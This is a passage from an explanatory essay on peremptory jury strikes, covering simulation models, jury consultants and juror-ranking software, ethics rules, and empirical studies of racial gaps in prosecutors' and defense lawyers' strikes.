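Strikes reduce variety considerably even when the population has no separate groups. In another of Ford's models, conviction probabilities follow a smooth curve with an average of 55.6%. On a typical random jury, members' probabilities ranged from 29.8% to 80.0%. When each side had 24 strikes on a panel of 60, the range shrank to between 52.0% and 59.9%, though the average rose by less than half a percentage point. With a more ordinary six strikes a side, the standard deviation of jurors' probabilities fell by about half. Most of the people removed in such a model are not the partisans whom defenders of strikes might want removed. Only 2.1% of Ford's population were more than 85% likely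 to convict, and 0.3% were less than 15% likely.

### Fewer extreme jurors but more one-sided juries

A strike procedure can remove extreme individuals and still produce more juries whose members all lean the same way. Flanagan (2015), in *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection*, proved that the two most common American procedures make it more likely that every juror comes from the same end of the range of opinion. He also proved that no strike procedure unambiguously makes such juries less likely.

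Half the population is more likely to convict than the median person, and half is less likely. A random jury of 12 comes entirely from the same half about once in 2,048 trials. Under the struck procedure, with a panel of 24 and six strikes a side, this happens whenever at least 18 panel members come from the same half, which is about once in 44 trials.

Strikes make the jurors' views correlated. On a random jury, one juror's view gives no information about another's. After the strikes, the jury is the middle of a single panel. If that panel happens to lean toward acquittal, so does its middle, because the prosecution doesn't have enough strikes to remove everyone it wants to. This fits what Kostyshak and Sukhatme found in Florida, where luck in the draw still affected convictions after both sides had used their strikes.

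The members of such a jury may hold moderate views. In the example, the prosecution has already removed the six people least likely to convict, so those who remain may be only slightly more lenient than average. But the jury includes no one from the other half of the population who might question the shared view.

Flanagan's model also bears on the old dispute over whether both sides should have the same number of strikes. He found that equal strikes help the prosecution if conviction must be unanimous and jurors' views are spread symmetrically around an average. If a jury has two members, one with a 0.1 probability of voting to convict and the other with a 0.9 probability, they convict with probability 0.09. Replacing them with two jurors at 0.5 leaves the average unchanged but raises the probability of conviction to 0.25. Removing both extremes hurts the defense because the reluctant juror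 helped it more than the eager juror helped the prosecution.

This gives some support to the federal rule that allows the defense more strikes in non-capital felonies. It does not show how many more the defense should have, and a population that leans strongly one way would need a separate calculation.

### When lawyers misjudge jurors

All these results depend on what lawyers can tell about a prospective juror. The models assume that both sides can read each person perfectly, but real lawyers often guess. If both sides guessed entirely at random, the jury would be as representative as the panel. The simulated figures are therefore better read as the possible effects of strikes than as a forecast.

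Bad guesses about jurors weaken some effects of strikes more than others. Moro and Van der Linden note that their results on groups and extremes hold even if the two sides' beliefs are wrong. If lawyers on both sides wrongly think that young people favor the defense, prosecutors will still remove young people, but the "extreme" jurors they remove will be extreme only in the lawyers' opinion. A shared stereotype can therefore leave a group underrepresented, which is the main harm of strikes, without the main benefit of excluding jurors who really are extreme. The predictions about conviction rates hold only if the lawyers' beliefs are accurate.

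The two sides may also differ in how well they can identify hostile jurors. Revesz (2016), in *Ideological Imbalance and the Peremptory Challenge*, examined lawyers who know only a person's race and gender and guess political views from them. He used party membership in a 2012 national survey as a stand-in for ideology. A lawyer who wanted to remove a liberal and struck a random member of a mostly Democratic group would remove a Democrat 59% of the time and a Republican 10% of the time. Removing a conservative was much harder, since only 34% of members of the most Republican groups were Republicans and 26% were Democrats.

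Revesz argues that equal numbers of strikes favor the side whose opponents are easier to spot. In 10,000 simulated juries without strikes, he found an average of 4.6 Democrats and 3.2 Republicans, and the other jurors belonged to neither party. With six strikes a side, the averages were 3.9 and 3.7. With 20 a side, they were 3.4 and 4.1, so the larger party in the population had become the smaller one on the jury. Revesz acknowledges that better questioning could reduce this effect, because a lawyer who can ask about gun ownership, for example, has less need to guess from appearance. He also allows that the pattern in party membership may be a product of its time, but his general point does not depend on which party benefits.

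Earlier models had already stopped requiring the two sides to agree about each juror. *Optimal Peremptory Challenges in Trials by Juries* (Roth, Kadane and Degroot, 1977) allowed the two lawyers to assess the same person differently, though each knew the other's assessment.

The sides may also differ in how well they plan. *Bounded Rationality and the Choice of Jury Selection Procedures* (Van der Linden, 2018) argues that a complex procedure gives an unfair advantage to the party that is better at strategy. Strike-and-replace looks more complex than a struck procedure, since a lawyer has to estimate thresholds that change with every juror, while the simplest struck procedure only requires her to rank the panel. But Van der Linden found that some common beliefs about which procedures are simple are wrong, so a court should not assume that a procedure with short rules is simple.

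The assumption about how juries decide is harder to fix. In the main model, the lawyers ignore deliberation and multiply 12 separate probabilities. They therefore underestimate the influence of a juror who can persuade others and overestimate that of one who gives way to the majority.

Salam (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy in Jury Selection*, changes a different part of this assumption. Her jurors vary both in how strongly they want to avoid a wrongful conviction and in how accurately they interpret the evidence, and each considers how the others are likely to vote. In her example of a two-person jury, the prosecution does better to strike a well-informed juror and keep a less informed one if the jurors are fairly willing to convict, but to keep the well-informed juror if they worry more about convicting an innocent person. Salam notes that Flanagan's results hold when jurors vote strategically,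 so one-sided juries do not depend on the simple voting rule. But when jurors also differ in accuracy, a side that ranks them by their leanings alone may strike someone who would have helped its case.

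## How lawyers and jury consultants choose whom to strike

Random strikes favor neither side, so to help her client, a lawyer has to predict how prospective jurors will vote. Suppose 18 of the 30 people left on a panel, or 60%, would vote to convict, and the defense lawyer has ten strikes. If eight of them remove people who would convict, the share falls to 50%. If all ten do, it falls to 40%.

Both sides strike jurors, so the result depends on which side better predicts how jurors would vote. Zeisel and Diamond, in *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (1978), worked this out for federal felony trials, where the prosecution has six strikes and the defense ten. If both sides predict perfectly, strikes turn a majority for conviction into a majority for acquittal only when 51% to 56% of the panel would convict. If the defense predicts perfectly and the prosecution does no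 better than chance, this happens on panels where up to 70% would convict. If only the prosecution predicts well, it can get a jury with a majority for conviction from a panel where as few as 39% would convict.

These are the votes jurors would cast before deliberating, and deliberation seldom overturns the initial majority. In an earlier study of 225 criminal trials, Zeisel and the legal scholar Harry Kalven found that juries whose first vote was divided convicted 86% of the time when the majority favored conviction and acquitted 91% of the time when it favored acquittal.

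### Rules of thumb

Lawyers have long relied on stereotypes to make these predictions. In his 1936 magazine essay "How to Pick a Jury", the defense lawyer Clarence Darrow recommended Irish jurors and warned against Presbyterians. The practice continues. *The (Im)partial Jury* (2019) quotes a prediction that the defense in a sexual assault trial would want jurors who were Black, male, older and perhaps "celebrity worshippers". Lawyers also go by what they see in court, such as whether someone wears a suit, seems annoyed or avoids eye contact.

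Some of the rules of thumb lawyers use to choose whom to strike are right on average. Kostyshak and Sukhatme describe a 2014 study by Anwar and colleagues in which prosecutors tended to strike younger people and defense lawyers tended to strike older ones. Juries drawn from older panels did convict more often.

Kostyshak and Sukhatme's study tests lawyers' judgments without knowing what the lawyers based them on. They compared Florida defendants whose lawyers used every strike with defendants whose lawyers left one unused. A lawyer who runs out of strikes probably has a panel she dislikes. If her dislike had no basis, the two groups should have had similar conviction rates. But among Black defendants, the rate was about 19 percentage points higher when the lawyer had used every strike, and these defendants account for most of the overall difference. The comparison assumes that the two groups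 of cases were otherwise alike, which the researchers checked against the charges, the evidence and the lawyers' experience. The result suggests that lawyers can tell a bad panel from a good one, but it doesn't show how often they are right about a particular juror.

### Twelve trials with the struck jurors watching

A struck juror normally goes home, so nobody learns how she would have voted. Zeisel and Diamond persuaded three federal judges in Illinois to let them keep the struck jurors in the courtroom during 12 criminal trials. The lawyers handed in their strikes on paper, so that no juror would know which side had removed her and hold it against that side. Eighty-five struck jurors heard the evidence as shadow juries and voted by secret ballot at the end.

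The researchers then reconstructed the jury that would have sat if neither side had used strikes. It consisted of the first 12 people the judge had not removed for cause, some of whom had served on the real jury. From the struck jurors' ballots and interviews with the real jurors, they estimated how this jury would have split on its first vote. They used the 225 earlier trials to convert that split into a probability of conviction, and did the same for the real jury.

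In seven of the 12 trials, the strikes changed the probability by eight percentage points or less. The other five are below.

| Charge | Probability of conviction without strikes | Probability with strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft evasion | 41% | 23% |
| Buying a stolen television | 42% | 11% |
| Fraud against a mail-order company | 55% | 42% |
| Delaying the mail | 17% | 2% |
| Extortion and tax evasion by a politician | 84% | 12% |

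All five shifts favored the defense, and all five juries acquitted. The judges, who did not know what the researchers would find about the strikes, said they would have convicted in each case. They called three of the acquittals, including the politician's, "without merit".

Zeisel and Diamond also scored each lawyer from −100, for the worst possible strikes, to +100, for the best. A score of zero meant the strikes had left the balance of opinion on the panel unchanged. Prosecutors averaged −0.5 and defense lawyers +17.0, but individual scores ran from −62 to +62. In the politician's trial, the prosecutor scored −61 and the defense lawyer +19. The largest effect in the study therefore came more from the prosecutor striking jurors who favored his side than from the defense lawyer's strikes. The researchers could not tell skill from luck because they did not follow the same lawyers through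 several trials.

The figures are rough because in ten trials the researchers knew only how the real jury as a whole had split on its first vote, and in the other two, including the draft evasion case, they had to guess the split. The 12 trials were not a random sample, and judge and jury agreed on the verdict in only half of them, an unusually low rate.

Shadow jurors may also vote differently from real jurors because nothing depends on their verdict. A second group of shadow jurors, whom nobody had questioned individually, voted to convict 80% of the time and would have convicted every defendant. Zeisel and Diamond did not use this group as a benchmark. The struck jurors voted to convict 66% of the time, close to the real jurors' 61%, so they do not seem to have shared this bias.

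The low scores fit poorly with the Florida results, perhaps because the questioning differed. In the Illinois trials, the judges asked the questions, mostly about jobs, households and links to the case. The Florida lawyers could question prospective jurors themselves, so they had more information.

### The Harrisburg Seven and scientific jury selection

In 1972 a group of social scientists tried to replace lawyers' hunches with data. They volunteered to help the Harrisburg Seven, mostly Catholic antiwar activists charged with conspiring to kidnap Henry Kissinger. The trial was in a conservative part of Pennsylvania, and the defense expected a hostile jury.

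The method known as scientific jury selection begins with a survey of the community the jurors will come from. Interviewers ask people about their backgrounds and attitudes, describe the case and ask how they would vote. Analysts look for characteristics that go with a favorable vote and combine them into a profile. In court, the team rates each prospective juror against the profile, and the lawyers strike those with the worst ratings. The survey is useful because lawyers can often learn a juror's occupation even when they cannot learn the juror's opinions.

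In Harrisburg, the survey suggested that women and Democrats would favor the defense, and that religious people, college graduates and subscribers to *Reader's Digest* would favor the prosecution. The jury failed to agree on the main charges, which was a good result for the defendants. But Zeisel and Diamond mention that one of the jurors who held out for conviction was the mother of four conscientious objectors, and the defense would have had little reason to strike her.

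Similar teams helped other defendants in political trials. In *Do Trial Consultants Spell the End of Justice* (The Jury Expert, 2015), a critic of the industry recalls that its pioneers included John McConahay, a psychologist who worked for Joan Little, a Black prisoner accused of murder in North Carolina. From the 1980s, the work became a business, and most of it moved to civil suits in which companies had large sums at stake.

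### What consultants do today

Jury consultants now do much more than advise on strikes. According to Lat's *Why Jury Consultants Are Now Essential In High-Stakes Trials*, they run community surveys, focus groups and mock trials, help with jury selection and prepare visual aids. One firm has a staff of about 60, including psychologists, statisticians and graphics experts.

In a mock trial, people who resemble local jurors hear a shortened version of both sides' cases and discuss a verdict. The client learns which arguments work and what kinds of people resist them. Before the real trial, a consultant may suggest questions for voir dire or a written questionnaire, then rate the answers, watch prospective jurors in court and recommend strikes. Some consultants also try to predict who will lead the deliberations, since a persuasive opponent on the jury can do more damage than a quiet one.

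Consultants disagree about how scientific jury selection is. Robert Hirschhorn, whom Lat interviewed for Bloomberg Law, runs focus groups but thinks nothing replaces looking a prospective juror in the eye. Others say they follow the data even when it is counterintuitive. A few claim they can read people from their posture, breathing or pupils, but research psychologists dismiss this claim.

### How well background and attitudes predict votes

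Demographic characteristics usually account for only about 5% to 15% of the variation in verdicts. Suppose half of all jurors have some trait and half of all jurors vote each way. A lawyer using the trait to predict votes would be right 61% of the time if it accounts for 5% of the variation and 69% of the time if it accounts for 15%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The direction of a trait's effect can also change with the case. Men vote to convict more often than women in some kinds of trial and less often in others.

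Jurors' attitudes generally predict their votes better than demographic traits do, especially when the attitudes concern the issue in dispute. In rape trials, for example, attitudes toward rape predict votes better than gender does. The accuracy of systematic selection methods also depends on the case. In one experiment with four criminal cases, training lawyers in such a method improved their predictions in the drug-sale and court-martial cases, but not in the murder and drunk-driving cases. The method helped where jurors' characteristics were most strongly linked to their votes.

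Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, recruited 410 mock jurors online, gave them a questionnaire and had them decide a lawsuit over a dismissal from work. Three professional consultants read the questionnaires and predicted which jurors would favor the employee and which the employer. The researchers also trained two statistical models on data from 273 of the jurors and tested them on the other 137.

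| Method | Correct predictions among 137 jurors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of three consultants | 69.3% |
| Model that compares each juror with similar ones | 79.6% |
| Model that combines many decision trees | 81.8% |

The consultants beat chance, but by less than their score suggests. The published figures imply that 78 of the 137 jurors sided with the employee, so someone who predicted that every juror would do so would have been right 57% of the time.

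The models had learned from the votes of 273 people who had already judged the same case. The consultants had not seen those votes, so the two methods did not have quite the same information, although Murthy and colleagues describe it as identical. A real party would need to pay for a similar survey before it could build such a model. The study also covered only one civil case, left out people who sided with neither party and did not test predictions based on spoken answers. ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors* (2023) identified Murthy as the founder of a startup developing jury-selection software.

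Adding race and gender to the questionnaire answers did not improve the models at all. The best predictors were opinions about fairness at work, discrimination and responsibility. If these results hold in other cases, a lawyer who can ask about relevant attitudes gains little by guessing from a juror's race.

### Why a winning record proves little

Consultants often point to the trials their clients have won, but most of those clients might have won anyway. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) describes a survey of some 3,500 trials in which judges agreed with the jury's verdict 78% of the time. This suggests that the evidence decides most cases, whoever sits on the jury. A consultant who worked mainly for clients with strong evidence would have an excellent record even if her advice were worthless. Clients who can afford a consultant can also afford good lawyers,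 and they can settle weak cases before trial.

A jury consultant's effect on a verdict is hard to isolate because no one retries the same case without the consultant for comparison. Clients also usually buy several kinds of help at once, so any improvement could come from better arguments rather than better strikes. Joan Little's lawyers used both an astrologer and social scientists, and her acquittal does not show that either helped. After O. J. Simpson's acquittal, a former prosecutor gave more credit to the trial's location than to the defense's consultant.

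Hirschhorn claims that his focus groups correctly predict who will be found liable in civil cases more than 80% of the time. This is more informative than a win rate, because a prediction can be proved wrong. But the figure is close to the rate at which judges and juries agree, so it may largely show that many cases have a predictable outcome. A consultant could also predict verdicts well without knowing which of 30 strangers to strike.

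Outsiders can rarely check such claims because consultants do the research privately for clients. Heise and Heise (2026), in *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science*, argue that this work should meet some standards of transparency, since it is meant to influence trials. They think contracts between consultants and clients are the best way to set those standards, and that law schools should teach lawyers to better evaluate the work they buy. Contracts might protect clients from bad research, but outsiders still would not learn how well consultants predict.

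Jury consultants argue that even a small advantage can be worth a great deal when the stakes are high. In a $100 million lawsuit, raising the chance of winning by two percentage points is worth $2 million on average, far more than most consultants charge. An improvement of that size would be almost impossible to detect in anyone's trial record. The argument about stakes is sound, but it shows only that a small advantage would be worth paying for, not that consultants provide one. Consultants also argue that they merely help clients within an adversarial system, as lawyers do, and that they can remove unfavorable jurors but cannot pick favorable ones. The last argument is weaker, given how far strikes alone can reshape a jury.

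Jury consultants also have a stake in the rules, because they would lose business if strikes disappeared, though they could still advise on challenges for cause and on arguments. The American Society of Trial Consultants' *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* opposes abolishing strikes and argues that there are better ways to deal with bias in their use.

### Searching jurors' online records

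Public records can reveal a prospective juror's party registration, political donations, home value, lawsuits and bankruptcies. Social media may add years of opinions and photographs. A person would struggle to read all this for a whole panel, particularly when the list arrives on the morning of trial, so companies sell software that does it. The ABA Journal describes products that search the internet for information about jurors, look for signs of bias in their posts and rank the jurors for a particular case.

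Some consultants doubt the rankings. Richard Gabriel, who runs a consulting firm, told the ABA Journal that software is excellent for gathering data but that social media research "absolutely" cannot predict how jurors will decide. People post what they want others to see, and a job title reveals little about how someone behaves in a group. His firm competes with the software, but there is a real gap in the evidence, because the experiment by Murthy and colleagues used answers to case-specific questions, not old posts.

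Use of these tools has grown anyway. The Jury Expert now describes AI as a primary research tool for trial consultants. Simulated juries are also on the market, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Jury Simulator Cofounder Blocked From Using Trade Secrets* (2025) reports a trade-secrets dispute involving one. Rabb's *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements* (2026), published in an insurance trade magazine, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers are adopting the technology. The claim in its title suits insurers, who pay many of those verdicts, and larger awards could have many other causes.

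The professional rules mainly restrict contact with jurors. In 2014 the American Bar Association advised that lawyers may view what jurors have made public online but may not communicate with them. Individual judges can be stricter. *When Jury Duty Means Surrendering Your Digital Life* (Faulkner, 2025) cites a 2014 survey in which about 26% of federal judges barred lawyers from researching jurors on social media. In 2024 a Massachusetts judge forbade both sides in a patent case to research jurors online (Law360, *Google Can't Google Potential Jurors Before AI Patent Trial*, 2024).

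Even looking at a profile can count as contact. In October 2025, Judge William Orrick in California fined a law firm $10,000 because investigators working for its jury consultant had viewed profiles on LinkedIn, which can notify users when someone looks at their page. Orrick said lawyers should not be "rummaging around in the lives of prospective jurors" (Thyagarajan, *US court fines Alston & Bird for LinkedIn searches*). He blamed the firm for failing to supervise its consultants, although the breach was unintentional and the firm had reported it.

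Other authorities push lawyers to search more. The Missouri Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that parties must check jurors' litigation records before the trial or lose the right to complain later about what those records show. The District of Columbia Bar has said that competent representation may require looking at social media. Mondaq's *Social Media Research on Prospective Jurors* defends such searches because a juror's posts may contradict what she tells the judge. This is a good argument for checking the answers jurors give in court, but it does not justify a full psychological profile of everyone on the panel.

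In a 2016 case between Oracle and Google, Judge William Alsup objected that "the jury is not a fantasy team composed by consultants." He worried that lawyers would tailor their arguments to jurors' private interests, and that jurors would be less willing to obey the ban on doing their own research if they knew the lawyers were researching them. He wanted lawyers who researched jurors to tell the panel their plans beforehand and keep a record of the research. According to Faulkner, no other court has adopted these conditions.

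### Discrimination by consultants and software

In July 2025 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 517, which addresses when a discriminatory strike is also professional misconduct. The ABA's model rules forbid lawyers to discriminate in their work on grounds including race, sex, age and disability, but make an exception for "legitimate advocacy". Blazejewski (2025), in *Navigating Jury Selection Ethics*, explains that the committee refused to extend this exception to unlawful strikes. A lawyer commits misconduct if she knows, or reasonably should know, that her strike is unlawful.

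The opinion does not go beyond the existing law on strikes. By Spahn's summary, lawyers may still strike people because of their age, marital status, disability or socioeconomic status unless another law prohibits it. A judge's finding that a strike violated Batson does not by itself prove misconduct, partly because disciplinary cases require stronger proof.

Lawyers are responsible for discriminatory strikes even when they follow someone else's advice. If a client orders a lawyer to strike jurors because of their race, she must refuse. If a client or consultant offers a neutral reason that looks suspicious, she must find out whether it is genuine. If software ranks the jurors, the ABA committee expects her to exercise "sufficient due diligence to acquire a general understanding of the methodology". Herman, in *Steve Herman Examines ABA's Formal Opinion on Discrimination in Jury Selection*,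 notes that the committee was concerned about programs that learn from incomplete or biased data. He also points out that states discipline lawyers, and only some states have adopted the underlying rule.

A general understanding of the software may not be enough to detect discrimination. One company says its ratings do not use race, sex, religion or age, but its scoring method is proprietary. A program can omit race and still rely on something closely related to it, such as a juror's neighborhood. A lawyer would learn more by comparing the program's rankings of Black and white jurors than by reading a description of its method, but the committee's standard does not clearly require that comparison. Faulkner objects more broadly that the opinion addresses biased rankings but not whether software should compile such detailed files on jurors at all.

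### When only one side can pay

A full consulting engagement can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and some have cost as much as $500,000. Murthy and colleagues note that most public defenders, legal aid organizations and small firms cannot afford this.

How unfair it is for only one side to have a jury consultant depends on whether consultants improve their clients' predictions about jurors, which has been poorly tested. If they do, a trial with one consultant is less fair than a trial with two, because strikes can shift a verdict most when only one side predicts well. If consultants add little, the client has mostly wasted its money, although the public may still believe that rich parties can buy juries.

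Cheaper software could narrow the gap between richer and poorer parties. Murthy and colleagues suggest that public defenders could use statistical models in place of consultants. But a model needs data on how people respond to the particular case, and the richer party can pay for a larger survey. A public defender with dozens of clients could hardly commission a survey for each trial.

Some parties also have information that an opponent cannot buy. Before a 2026 trial over the alleged harms of social media addiction, school districts asked a federal court in California to bar Meta and other companies from using their internal data to investigate potential jurors. The companies did not contest the request, and the judge granted it in April, according to *Meta, Others Can't Look At Internal Data To Probe Jury Pool* (Atkins, 2026). In January, *Meta, others face likely ban on using AI, other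 tools* (Yuan, 2026) reported that a ban in a related Los Angeles case might also cover AI and facial recognition.

Instead of banning research on jurors, a court could make the better-informed side share what it knows. The firm that Judge Orrick fined voluntarily gave its LinkedIn findings to the other side and kept them from the lawyer who was to question the jurors. Reformers have proposed a similar rule for consultants' surveys, which would let a poorer party use research that its opponent had paid for. Sharing would make the contest fairer, but two well-informed sides can also remove more of the jurors who lean most strongly either way. A ban protects jurors' privacy, but with less information, both sides may fall back on stereotypes.

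## What strikes do to juries and verdicts

Researchers can measure the effects of racial stereotypes more easily than those of other stereotypes, because court files show whom each side struck and questionnaires or public records show most prospective jurors' race.

### Whom prosecutors strike

Grosso and O'Brien (2012), in *A Stubborn Legacy*, examined jury selection in 173 capital proceedings in North Carolina, covering the people on the state's death row in July 2010. A 2009 state law let these prisoners have their sentences reduced to life without parole if they could show, including with statistics, that race had been a significant factor in the use of strikes. Grosso and O'Brien counted only people whom prosecutors could have struck, excluding anyone the judge had removed for cause and anyone who came up after the prosecution had run out of strikes.

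Prosecutors struck 52.6% of the Black panel members (636 of 1,208) and 25.7% of the others (1,592 of 6,185). The gap was about as wide in trials from 2005 to 2010 as in trials from the early 1990s.

Something other than race might explain such a gap. In a 2003 poll, 67% of white Americans supported the death penalty, compared with 39% of Black Americans. A prosecutor in a capital case has reason to strike people with doubts about it. Grosso and O'Brien therefore collected details about a random quarter of the panel members and excluded from the analysis, in turn, those with characteristics that might worry a prosecutor.

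| Panel members compared | Black members struck | Others struck |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the prosecution could strike | 52.6% | 25.7% |
| Without those who had reservations about the death penalty | 44.5% | 20.8% |
| Without those accused of a crime, or close to someone accused | 50.3% | 23.7% |
| Without the unemployed | 49.0% | 24.7% |
| Without those who knew someone involved in the trial | 53.2% | 25.4% |
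| Without anyone in the four groups above | 39.7% | 19.0% |

The ratio in every row is about two to one. In a regression that controlled for several characteristics, the odds of being struck were 2.48 times as high for Black panel members as for others. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a ratio of odds is larger than the matching ratio of probabilities. The unadjusted North Carolina figures give a ratio of 2.0 in probabilities and 3.2 in odds. The drop from 3.2 to 2.48 suggests that the other characteristics explain some of the gap, but less than half.

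These cases all ended in a death sentence, so the rates may not hold for capital trials in which the jury chose life or acquitted. The funders included the Center for Death Penalty Litigation, which had an interest in the result. But where possible, the staff who looked up people's race in public records didn't know whom the prosecutor had struck, and in a test their findings matched more direct sources 98% of the time. Local figures are less reliable. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Focus on Race* reports a similar gap in one North Carolina district, 51.4% against 28.1%, but prosecutors there could strike from only 72 Black panel members.

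A regression cannot control for a juror's tone of voice or expression if nobody recorded it. An experiment by Sommers and Norton, which Grosso and O'Brien describe, avoids this problem. College students, law students and trial lawyers played a prosecutor with one strike left in the trial of a Black defendant. They chose whether to strike a journalist who had investigated police misconduct or a person who was skeptical of statistics, and the researchers decided at random which of the two was Black. Participants struck each juror more often when that juror was Black, and almost never mentioned race when they explained why. The evidence is weakest for the trial lawyers, who matter most, because there were only 28 of them and the difference among them was of marginal statistical significance.

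### How large the gap was in Mississippi

*It's Still about Race* (DeCamp and DeCamp, 2020) found a higher figure in one Mississippi court district, using records of 2,542 panel members from 89 criminal trials. The study used each person's recorded characteristics to estimate how likely someone with those characteristics was to be Black, then compared Black and white panel members with similar estimates. Prosecutors were 4.51 times as likely to strike the Black panel members as the white ones.

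DeCamp and DeCamp's fourfold figure is almost certainly a ratio of probabilities, because they use the word "odds" for earlier studies' results but "times as likely" for their own. Guo's (2026) analysis of the same records, *Batson's Blind Spot*, also fits this reading. After adjusting for 120 characteristics, Guo found a gap of 37 percentage points in strike rates, with the odds of being struck nearly seven times as high for Black jurors. Strike rates of about 49% and 12% would produce both figures, and 49 is about four times 12. The distinction matters because a well-known study of Philadelphia found an adjusted odds ratio of about 4.5, which looks similar but describes a much smaller gap.

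Mississippi's figure may be high partly because reporters collected the records while investigating the district attorney Doug Evans, whose district is unlikely to be typical. Over six trials of one man, Curtis Flowers, Evans had struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors he could have removed. Other places have smaller but still large gaps. Grosso and O'Brien cite studies in which prosecutors struck Black panel members at more than three times the white rate in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, and more than twice the white rate in Dallas.

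Guo also found that the gap was widest among people who knew the defendant or had a friend or relative accused of a crime. Prosecutors have a reason to strike such people whatever their race, but they apparently acted on it more often when the person was Black.

Researchers need adjusted strike rates, which compare similar people, to judge whether prosecutors discriminate. Unadjusted rates are the right measure of how strikes change the jury, because a Black panel member struck over her brother's past arrest is still missing from it.

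### When the defense strikes back

Defense lawyers do the reverse. In Mississippi they were 4.21 times as likely to strike white panel members as Black ones. In 13 felony trials in a North Carolina county, 87% of their strikes fell on white people, who made up 68% of the panels. The Philadelphia study, by Baldus and colleagues, covered 317 capital trials and has rates for both sides:

| | Black panel members struck | Others struck |
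|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | 51% | 26% |
| Defense | 26% | 54% |

A person reaches the jury only if neither side strikes them. If these rates apply one after the other, 36% of Black panel members (0.49 × 0.74) and 34% of the others (0.74 × 0.46) remain, so two lopsided sets of strikes can leave the racial balance almost unchanged.

Shari Diamond and colleagues studied 277 civil jury trials for *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009). According to Kostyshak and Sukhatme's summary, strikes were related to jurors' race and ethnicity, but the two sides' strikes tended to cancel each other out.

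This cancellation holds only on average. In *Racially Imbalanced Peremptory Challenges by the Defense as a Reactionary Process*, DeCamp and DeCamp studied 208 Mississippi trials and found that the average Black share of the jury did not change significantly after strikes, but that it varied more from one jury to the next. Two juries with one and seven Black members have the same average as two with four each, but a defendant tried by the jury with one does not benefit from the jury with seven. This larger study seems to conflict with their earlier paper, which concluded that strikes made juries less diverse. The later result deserves more weight on that point because it measured the makeup of the juries directly, whereas the earlier one inferred it from strike rates.

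The legal objection remains even when the two sides' strikes cancel out. The Supreme Court has held that a strike based on race wrongs the person removed as well as the defendant, and the defense's removal of a white juror does not undo the wrong to a Black juror struck by the prosecution. The Black and white jurors who remain may also differ from those who were struck. If prosecutors remove the Black panel members most skeptical of the police, and defense lawyers remove the white ones most trusting of them, the strikes can change the jury's opinions without changing its racial balance.

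### What one Black panel member changed

Lawyers strike along racial lines because they expect it to affect the verdict. A prosecutor may strike differently in a strong case than in a weak one, so testing whether a jury's racial makeup affects the verdict requires juries that differ by chance. The random draw of the panel provides this variation.

*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) examines felony trials held between 2000 and 2010 in Sarasota and Lake counties, Florida, where some jury panels had no Black members because of who happened to be called that day. Juries from all-white panels convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the panel had at least one Black member.

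Differences in the evidence against Black and white defendants might explain the 16-point gap on its own. But because the panels were drawn at random, it is hard to see how those differences would explain why the gap vanished with only one kind of panel.

The gap closed even when the Black panel member did not end up on the jury. One possible explanation is that a prosecutor who strikes that person has one fewer strike to use on everyone else, so a white juror who leans toward acquittal may stay on the jury. If so, a single Black panel member can help a Black defendant because the prosecutor uses a strike to remove her. As Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, this possibility makes it hard to use the study to estimate the effect of having a Black juror.

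The result also comes from two largely white counties. Kostyshak and Sukhatme could not repeat the test in their more diverse Florida county, where only 18 of 567 cases had a panel without a Black member. But other studies that rely on the random draw also found that who is drawn affects verdicts. Kostyshak and Sukhatme report that Flanagan found in 2018 that North Carolina panels with more white members convicted more often. In two other Florida counties, Hoekstra and Street found in 2021 that conviction rates on drug charges fell by 18 percentage points when the expected share of jurors of the defendant's own gender rose by about 10 points.

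These studies show that who sits on a panel affects the verdict, which must be true for strikes to matter, and that lawyers can gain from influencing who remains. None of them isolates the effect of strikes.

### Lucky and unlucky panels

Lawyers notice more about prospective jurors than race, gender and age. Kostyshak and Sukhatme compared defendants whose lawyers used every strike with defendants whose lawyers did not. This comparison can also capture those other traits because it relies on the lawyers' own view of the panel. They measured the share of the remaining charges on which the defendant was convicted, including by plea after jury selection.

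That share was about 12 percentage points higher in the 185 cases where the defense used every strike than in the 125 where it left one unused. Black defendants account for most of this difference. Their gap was about 19 points, while the gap for everyone else was 4 to 7 points, which could be chance. A direct test of the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so these results do not establish that luck matters more for Black defendants. Each group is small, with only about 160 Black defendants in the main comparison.

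Conviction rates jumped only when defendants' lawyers had used every strike and may have wanted to remove someone else but could not. Defendants whose lawyers left one strike unused did about as well as those whose lawyers left two. If the pattern arose because lawyers with bad cases strike more people, conviction rates should have climbed steadily with the number of strikes. The results also held among public defenders, which makes it less likely that they reflect differences in lawyers' skill.

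Among cases that reached a verdict, the effect shrank slightly and lost statistical significance when the researchers counted a conviction on any charge as a loss for the defendant. It also often lost significance when they allowed for differences among individual lawyers, though that left few cases per lawyer. Florida uses six-person juries in non-capital cases, and one unfavorable juror is a larger share of six than of twelve, so luck may matter less where juries are larger.

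The estimate may also be too low. Some lawyers who used every strike had wanted to remove exactly that many people and were satisfied with the result. Counting them as unlucky makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

Kostyshak and Sukhatme conclude from this that giving both sides more strikes could help defendants, particularly Black defendants. When a defense lawyer runs out of strikes, people she wanted to remove can sit on the jury. A higher limit would let her remove some of them, so a bad draw would hurt her client less. Prosecutors would also get more strikes, but they seem to need them less. They used all their strikes in 17% of cases, compared with 31% for the defense, and their running out had no significant effect on convictions.

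They also propose using their comparison to check existing rules. If a court's limit on strikes is high enough, either few lawyers should reach it or reaching it should not predict the verdict.

The reasoning is plausible, but the limit on strikes never changed during the study, so the researchers had to infer the effects of other limits by comparing good and bad draws under the same rules. Prosecutors who rarely use their last strike today might find uses for more. And when a conviction must be unanimous, a single holdout can prevent it, so losing a juror who is very reluctant to convict can hurt the defense more than losing a very eager one helps it. More strikes could therefore make verdicts depend less on luck and still raise the average conviction rate.

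### Convictions after Arizona ended strikes

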